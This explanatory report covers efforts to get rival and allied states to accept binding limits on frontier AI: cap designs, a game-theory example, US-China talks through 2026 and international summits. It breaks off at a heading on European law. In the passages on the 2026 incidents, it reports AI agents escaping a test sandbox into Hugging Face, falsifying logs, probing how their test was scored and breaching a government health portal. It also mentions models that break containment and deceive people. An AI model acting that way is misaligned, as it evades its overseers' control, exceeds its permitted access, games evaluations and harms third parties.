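# Persuading rival and allied states to accept binding limits on advanced AI

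## What states would be asked to accept, and why they hold back

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, do nearly all the work of developing them. The chips and data centres that train and run AI models, known as compute, cost too much for almost everyone else. Some researchers, officials and company heads think this work could end very badly, because people could use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons, or because humans could lose control of the systems. Many of them want governments to agree to limit it. A binding limit is a restriction on AI development or use that a state accepts as an obligation, with some consequence for breaking it. Neither the United States nor China has accepted one so far.

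The case for a binding limit is largely about time. Before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the means of controlling AI need time to catch up with its abilities, that economic and geopolitical pressure leaves little time, and that the two governments could help create more. The case against a limit also starts from competition between states. An essay on the legal-affairs site Lawfare calls the race for AI supremacy misguided, but grants that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out. A government that takes this risk seriously will first want to know whether a proposed limit would leave it behind a rival.

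### Forms a limit could take

The easiest limit to write down is a cap on training compute, which would forbid any training run above a chosen number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, using a very large body of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap is attractive because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity before the model exists.

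Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which weakens any cap based on it. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, warns that steady gains in efficiency may erode any control based on compute. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also weakens a cap, because a training run below the cap can reproduce abilities first developed in someone else's much larger run. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. States would probably have to lower a cap over time to keep it effective.

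A capability threshold directly limits the ability that people fear. It might forbid any system that can break into well-defended networks unaided. But someone has to measure that ability, the parties have to trust the measurement, and a developer may cross the threshold during training, before anyone has run a test.

Testing before release is the most practised form of limit. China already requires developers to register and test models at home, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that its rules have not dramatically slowed innovation there. Such testing matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and alter, because nobody can recall these models after release. But a release test does not cover a model that its developer is still using internally, and the Center for American Progress points to recent cases in which internal models escaped containment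 and hacked third parties.

The most demanding limit is a pause, under which states stop developing more capable systems for a fixed period or until they agree that some condition holds. A pause depends entirely on verification, the means by which parties check that others comply. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware, and claims that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for very large runs, but it is less convincing for a pause that also covers research, because a few people with a good idea and a modest number of chips would leave much less for an inspector to find.

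Any of these could also be a voluntary pledge, perhaps in nearly the same words. A government that drops a pledge suffers some embarrassment, while one that breaks a binding limit loses something it could foresee losing, such as a benefit, a market, or the other parties' restraint. The Bletchley Declaration, issued by 28 countries and the European Union at a British summit in 2023, carries no such consequence. China's testing rules are domestic law, so they bind Chinese developers but give the United States no ground for complaint if Beijing repeals them.

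### Whose consent matters

The United States comes first because the most advanced AI is developed there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by an index that combines many tests into one score. The only non-American companies close behind are Chinese.

Some people doubt that China's consent is needed at all. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. The need for coordination rests on the premise that China would otherwise overtake it. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, writes in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will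 pull ahead. On that reasoning, the United States could slow down by as much as its lead without asking anyone, but would need China's agreement to slow down further. It could slow down more on its own if Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, because a slower frontier leaves less to copy. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends heavily on distillation.

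Another group of states controls parts of the chip supply. Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into them. The Netherlands and Japan control key points in the supply of chip-making machinery, and CeSIA notes that Washington has relied on their cooperation in its export controls. These states could make a compute cap enforceable by recording where chips go, or ruin it by selling to a state outside the agreement.

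Other states matter because AI firms and data centres can move. CeSIA argues for international rules because strict standards in one country leave developers elsewhere free to build something that endangers everybody. Firms can also rent computing capacity abroad, which is easier than moving. Data centres in other Asian countries have for some time leased capacity to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules against the practice. These host countries are unlikely to overtake the United States or China, but if a limit leaves them out, developers will be able to get around it by using their data centres.

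### How far China is behind

The size of the American lead determines how long the United States could slow down alone and how much each side would risk by entering an agreement. Analysts usually measure the lead as the number of months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model that performed as well.

The measured gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models depends heavily on the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it roughly equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI estimates one ability score for each model from all the questions, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored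 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time.

The two models scored 90 and 96 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 and 78 on a private CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, which is a reason for some caution. But its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had results and developers cannot easily train for questions they have never seen.

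Other estimates from 2026 fall in the same region:

- Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model of the previous December overall, and one of February in cyber ability. That makes gaps of about six and four months.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, as quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability for two Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
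- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

It is harder to tell whether the US lead is shrinking or growing. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, a record low and down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores on a single leaderboard (81.1 against 83.4) and can't be converted into months. Late in November, Tom's Hardware reported the opposite trend. The best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American one 65, though the index had recently changed its method. Tom's Hardware also reported a projection that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation might stretch the gap to nine months.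 Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

Seven months is a fair central figure for December 2026, with anything from four to nine defensible.

### Joining, complying and coming out ahead

Participation is whether a state joins an agreement, and compliance is whether it keeps to the agreement after joining. They fail for different reasons and need different remedies. A state that expects the agreement to leave it worse off stays out. Better inspections will not persuade it to join, but a better offer might. A state that likes the agreement may still join and cheat if it thinks it can avoid detection.

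The remedies can also work against each other. Strict inspection makes cheating harder, but it exposes military and commercial secrets, so states have more to lose by joining. If inspection is loosened to protect those secrets, every cautious government has a reason to stay out, because it cannot tell whether the others will keep their word.

States also hold back because of relative gains, meaning what a state wins or loses compared with its rival. Two governments might both be safer and richer under a limit and still fail to agree because one would gain more than the other. The United States leads China by about seven months, so which country gains more depends on how the limit is designed. A pause that stops both countries where they are would preserve the American lead and require China to accept second place for as long as the pause lasts. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China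 catch up, and the United States would give up its lead. No design is neutral, though payments or other concessions could make up part of the difference.

Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research centre GovAI, that the United States should widen its lead so that it could slow down comfortably. None had a clear answer when Qian asked how wide the lead would have to be. Qian thinks much of the unease comes from misreading Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips, and spare power cannot replace them. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

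This argument is persuasive for a slowdown of some months, but less so for a ten-year limit, which would give China time to build its own chips and put the electricity to use. People who understand the situation correctly may still oppose limits because they think the benefits of faster progress in medicine, industry and defence outweigh a danger they consider small, or that no inspection could be good enough to stake national security on.

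### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would subtract 20 from each state's payoff, whichever state caused it. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races, p if both do, and zero if neither does. A state's expected payoff is its benefit minus 20 times that probability.

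| What one state gets | Before any risk | Low risk (q = 0.02, p = 0.04) | High risk (q = 0.10, p = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other restrains | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| It restrains, the other races | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

When the risk is low, a state whose rival restrains gets 3.6 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 1.2 by racing and 0.6 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1.2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't help, because even a state that is certain its rival will keep its word gains 0.6 by cheating.

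At the high risk, racing alone yields only 2, so a state that trusts its rival does better to restrain. But racing is still the best reply to a racer, since −0.4 is better than −1. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability x, its expected payoff is 4x − 1 from restraint and 2.4x − 0.4 from racing, so restraint is better when x exceeds 0.375.

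Fear stops a state from racing alone once q passes 0.05, because the expected loss then outweighs the extra point it would win. Fear stops it from joining a race already under way only if p − q, the danger its own entry adds, also passes 0.05. In both columns, p − q is 0.02. So a government can believe that AI is gravely dangerous and still race, without contradicting itself, if it thinks the other side will race whatever it does.

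Now suppose that only one state believes the high figures. The unworried state still sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The worried state foresees this and races too. Joint restraint fails unless the unworried state either receives a side payment (money, technology or another benefit given in return for joining or complying) worth more than 0.6 or faces a penalty for racing worth more than 0.6. The worried state has reason to pay, since by its own estimate joint restraint raises its payoff from −0.4 to 3. But if it pays only while both restrain, the payment must stay below 1, or the worried state would do better to race alone for 2. Penalties depend on detection, so a penalty of 2 deters the unworried state only if the chance of getting caught is above 30 per cent.

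Joint restraint is harder to reach when states care about relative gains. Suppose each state adds to its own payoff some fraction w of its lead over the other. Racing alone gives a lead of 3 at either level of risk, because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally. At the high risk, racing alone is worth 2 + 3w, compared with 3 for joint restraint. Once w exceeds one third, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though both states believe in the danger.

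The incentives that governments have tried, or might try, each change a different number in this example:

- Shared belief in danger raises the q and p on which governments act. It has to reach both of them.
- Benefits, such as money or access to technology, add to what a state gets for restraint. They can reward joining, complying or both.
- Penalties take away from what racing pays. They include export controls, threats, and trade restrictions on non-parties, rules that members may not trade certain goods with states outside the agreement.
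- Assurance raises x. Verification is the main source of it, and it also makes penalties credible, since nobody can punish a violation they have not noticed.

The example leaves out a lot, including some factors that make agreement more likely. Its states choose only once, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades. If the low-risk game is repeated and each state responds to a single betrayal by racing in every later round, restraint can hold without any outside penalty, provided that each state values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. But a state may hope that one breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, will settle the contest before its rival can respond. The threat of later retaliation would then do little to deter it.

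In the model, the two states are also equals, but in reality a leader and a follower are some seven months apart and have different things to lose. Each state can only restrain or race, and joint restraint carries no danger, although in reality an accident could still happen below any cap. The model leaves out third states that could sell chips to a racer, as well as companies and ministries that push a government in different directions. Finally, q is the same whichever state races. Many who want the United States to stay ahead would reject that assumption before any other, because they think the danger depends mostly on who develops advanced AI first.

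## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in 2024. By the end of 2026 their presidents had agreed on a regular dialogue and on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither agreement limits what either country may develop. The talks still show what each government was willing to put in writing about AI with its main rival and what it would only say aloud.

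### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts suggest they had different priorities. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. The two governments did not hold a second session while Biden was in office.

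The two presidents got further on a much narrower subject when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made this its policy and had been urging China and Russia to do the same. China gave up very little by agreeing, since the statement did not cover civilian AI or provide for inspections, and there was no sign that either military wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The statement reassures each side a little, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether either would accept a limit on something it wanted to do.

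### Two summits and two texts

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. AI was a minor item. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina, a Stanford forum of specialists, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that China wanted time. It had economic trouble at home and hoped to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

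Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the September summit would cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then took charge of the preparations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he focused on creating a communication channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

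After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points.

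| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of eight points |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Exchange on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
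| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The two versions are similar, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. Both refer to the "next" session of a supposedly new dialogue, so the governments may have counted the talks before the summit as the first session. They openly disagreed only about the name. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Mint reports that the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Neither text requires either government to report anything, and Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

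Foreign minister Wang Yi gave a fuller Chinese account in a briefing for reporters, *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026). He said that the leaders had also agreed to work together against the misuse of AI, and that Xi thought each country should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He explained that "fairness" in the formula for the relationship meant, among other things, that neither side would seek a unilateral, absolute advantage. On that reading, American export controls designed to keep China behind would violate the terms of the relationship that Trump had just endorsed, though American officials plainly don't read it that way.

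In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue with China should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

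### Shenzhen, November 2026

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, with no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Neither government appears to have published a result on testing methods.

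The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised session. The Korea Times had suspected in September that it would be, and Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the discussion was very general. Trump told NBC that both presidents thought at least minimal limits on super intelligence would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Zhang (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for him and adds that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

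The most specific result came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The only source for this is American and spoken. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included it, and the Chinese account does not mention military AI. The setting did allow written commitments. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

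Bessent also described the understanding in several ways that differ in meaning. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would break the first version but comply with the last. The difference matters to armed forces that are buying such drones. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

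On paper, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one from Lima because it covers military decisions in general, not only nuclear use. But it is weaker in form, and more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists finance, trade and foreign ministers at the talks, but nobody from either defence ministry. Humans could also take part in every decision but control few of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

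### Agents that entered real systems

Shared fear is the most obvious explanation for why the two rivals discussed safety at all, and incidents in 2026 gave them specific grounds for it. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that should have kept them isolated. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the episode. It concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

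Incidents like these give governments a reason to talk even if they do not trust each other's intentions. Nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen a break-in from American computers by software trying to cover its tracks, and could easily have mistaken it for an operation by American intelligence. An explanation from Washington within hours might have helped both governments a great deal.

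AI was on the presidents' agenda in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not start the talks. But it may well have shaped their outcome. A channel for incidents is a natural response to that summer's incidents, and a broad exchange on "risks and benefits" had been possible since 2024 without producing such a channel.

Officials in the two capitals described the danger differently. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, describes models that break out of test environments, look for flaws to gain access, fake identities and deceive people. Li concludes that no single country can contain the risk with its own rules. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication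 channel' for AI incidents*. By November he was slightly less dismissive, calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements, and joking that it might be "too super".

When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was wrong about the Hugging Face and Australian cases, in which the agents came from an American company. He may have been thinking of criminals who deliberately use Chinese open-weight models for attacks, which is a real but separate problem. Fear of this kind does not lead to restraint, because a government that mainly fears its rival's models has another reason to develop AI faster.

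An incident channel would also have to handle the two kinds of danger differently. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government can report its own accident and hope for understanding, but a call about a deliberate attack is closer to an accusation, which the other government has strong reason to deny.

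### The scientists' meetings

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI. No system should, for instance, copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. The agents of July 2026 came at least close to crossing the line on cyberattacks.

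At Venice in September 2024, the group recommended that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities prepare for emergencies together. At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that countries could verify. The participants have no power to commit anyone, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced officials. The governments' later agreement on an incident channel resembles the Venice proposal, but governments worried about accidents could have arrived at the idea of a telephone line independently.

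The scientists have already drafted some of the details missing from the official dialogue, so their influence would be easier to see if it ever became that specific. They have also shown that serious people in both countries can describe the danger in the same words, which removes one excuse for not talking. However, researchers who attend such meetings are probably more worried than the officials who would have to sign an agreement.

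### Politics in Washington

Trump's statements in November seem to contradict each other. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle AI. Within days he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work together on reasonable ones, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Straits Times reports that in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

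These positions may be more consistent than they sound. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue was welcome but could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). He was objecting to world bodies with authority over American companies, which a deal between two presidents need not create. If Trump shares this view, he might accept a limit agreed with Xi but reject an international inspectorate to enforce it. The United States and China would then have to inspect each other's sites themselves. Trump may instead have no settled view and say what suits his audience.

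His belief about the race is harder to reconcile with limits. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters while announcing the joint guardrails. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything will care about relative gains above all, and will resist any limit that brings China closer. Bessent said that the race has nothing to do with the agreement on human control of military operations. That distinction works for a promise that doesn't affect either side's place in the race, but it would not work for a cap on training compute or a pause.

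The administration is also divided. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, as did Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Bessent takes a harder line. His stance may make the incident channel he built easier to defend in Washington. Firms have mixed interests too. Chipmakers would lose sales under a compute cap, and developers have enormous investments to recover, yet the heads of some leading laboratories have proposed common limits. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

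The American public is more cautious about AI than the president. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. A poll later that year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Both polls were taken before the incidents of 2026.

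But these answers do not amount to support for a treaty. A large majority in the Gallup survey also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries, and we cannot tell from either figure what people would choose if safety meant letting China catch up. At the midterm elections in November 2026, voters in both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, partly because of noise and pollution near their homes. A politician could use that opposition to build support for slower AI development, but it could just as well lead companies to build data centres in other districts.

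### Politics in Beijing

Chinese officials say they want both development and safety. Li quotes Wang Yi as saying that one should fit good brakes before setting off. Li also describes the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side speeds up as the calls for braking get louder. She thinks the technology has no winner-takes-all ending. If Chinese leaders really believe this, they have less to fear from a limit than Trump does, but a country in second place would also want its rival to believe it.

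Much Chinese commentary is suspicious of American motives. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear of losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July. They expected the Americans to tighten controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

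This suspicion seems reasonable. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and after the meeting Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". To Beijing, a joint pause with inspectors could look like another way to keep China in second place. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for chips or a share in the benefits of frontier models in return, or for a ceiling high enough to let China catch up. The United States has offered none of these in the AI talks so far.

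Beijing also prefers a multilateral setting. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and promotes AI assistance for developing countries, and Li presents the bilateral dialogue as part of a global system of governance, which is the drift that Kratsios warned against. Public opinion probably puts less pressure to slow down on Chinese leaders than on American ones. An Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39 per cent of Americans. Online surveys in China tend to reach richer and more urban people, so the true gap may be smaller.

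### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the two countries can agree on. VOA reports his argument that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any cooperation. His view fits the record. The two governments have made promises about things that neither was planning to do and have agreed to exchange information that they choose themselves. They have not addressed the pace of development, where almost any rule would favor one side because of the seven-month gap.

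The main reply is that modest arrangements create the means for larger ones. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation. McGuire himself grants that talks can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. The precedent usually cited is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, shortly before they agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

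Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff for this. The Hugging Face case shows why company reporting must come first. By OpenAI's account, it concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Until then, the American government could not have warned anyone, even with a reliable line to Beijing.

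These steps would also help with a binding limit. A government that quickly learns what is happening inside its own laboratories is partway to showing a rival that it complies. Officials who have argued over what counts as a serious incident will find it easier to discuss a capability threshold. But Triolo also warns that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and verifying a cap would expose far more of that information than an occasional alert would.

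Experience since 2023 gives the optimists only moderate support. The Geneva talks led to no second session, and in 2026 the two governments had to agree on a dialogue again. But they have now committed to an incident channel, which they had not done in 2024, and Trump says he wants joint rules. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs taking up much of the agenda, and in Shenzhen they promised an action plan for the whole relationship. Naming the officials who would answer an alert and agreeing on what counts as an incident would not slow either country's laboratories. If the two governments can't do even that in the coming months, McGuire is probably right.

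## Allied and smaller states in summits, European law and the United Nations

Most governments will never train a frontier model, but a limit on AI could fail without their help with chips and data centres. Since 2023 these governments have signed several declarations on AI safety, and the European Union has passed a law that American and Chinese developers must obey if they want European customers. These choices suggest what would bring them into a binding agreement, and how much they could do if the United States and China stayed out.

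### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China signed the closing declaration, as SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reports. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* encourages frontier developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but lets the degree of openness depend on context. Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil also signed. They had no frontier developers to restrain, so they gave up nothing by signing and gained a place in the discussion.

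The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced firmer promises, mostly from companies. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, which could have been the start of a capability limit, but they have not agreed on a set. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign.

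| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Notable absences | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Openness from developers about risks and testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | United States, United Kingdom | Open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI |
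| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first count | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |

None of these texts is binding, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign the Paris one, giving different reasons. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that regulation could hold the technology back and that the United States intended to keep its lead, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. President Emmanuel Macron of France replied soon afterwards that AI needs rules in order to advance (tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*). The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

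Some critics suspected that London was simply following Washington. That may be part of it, but Britain has since signed at least one text that the United States refused. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Britain, France and Germany were among 35 states, out of more than 80 taking part, that endorsed non-binding principles. The United States and China declined, as did most of the others. Officials said governments feared falling behind rivals with fewer constraints, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. This fear apparently deterred governments even from a text with no legal force.

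Later that month both leading powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. A summary by the Indian portal Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, lists respect for national sovereignty among its themes, and that wording probably made the text easier for the Trump administration to accept. Fortune (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers (states with money and expertise but no frontier developers) a credible way to shape AI, and that some of those people left with mixed feelings.

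The summits' more lasting products are scientific. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with experts nominated by about 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part. After Seoul, ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU but not China, formed a network of public institutes that test advanced models. Small institutes can learn testing methods from the network that they could hardly develop alone, and applying a capability threshold would require people in many countries who know how to run such tests.

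### How European law reaches foreign developers

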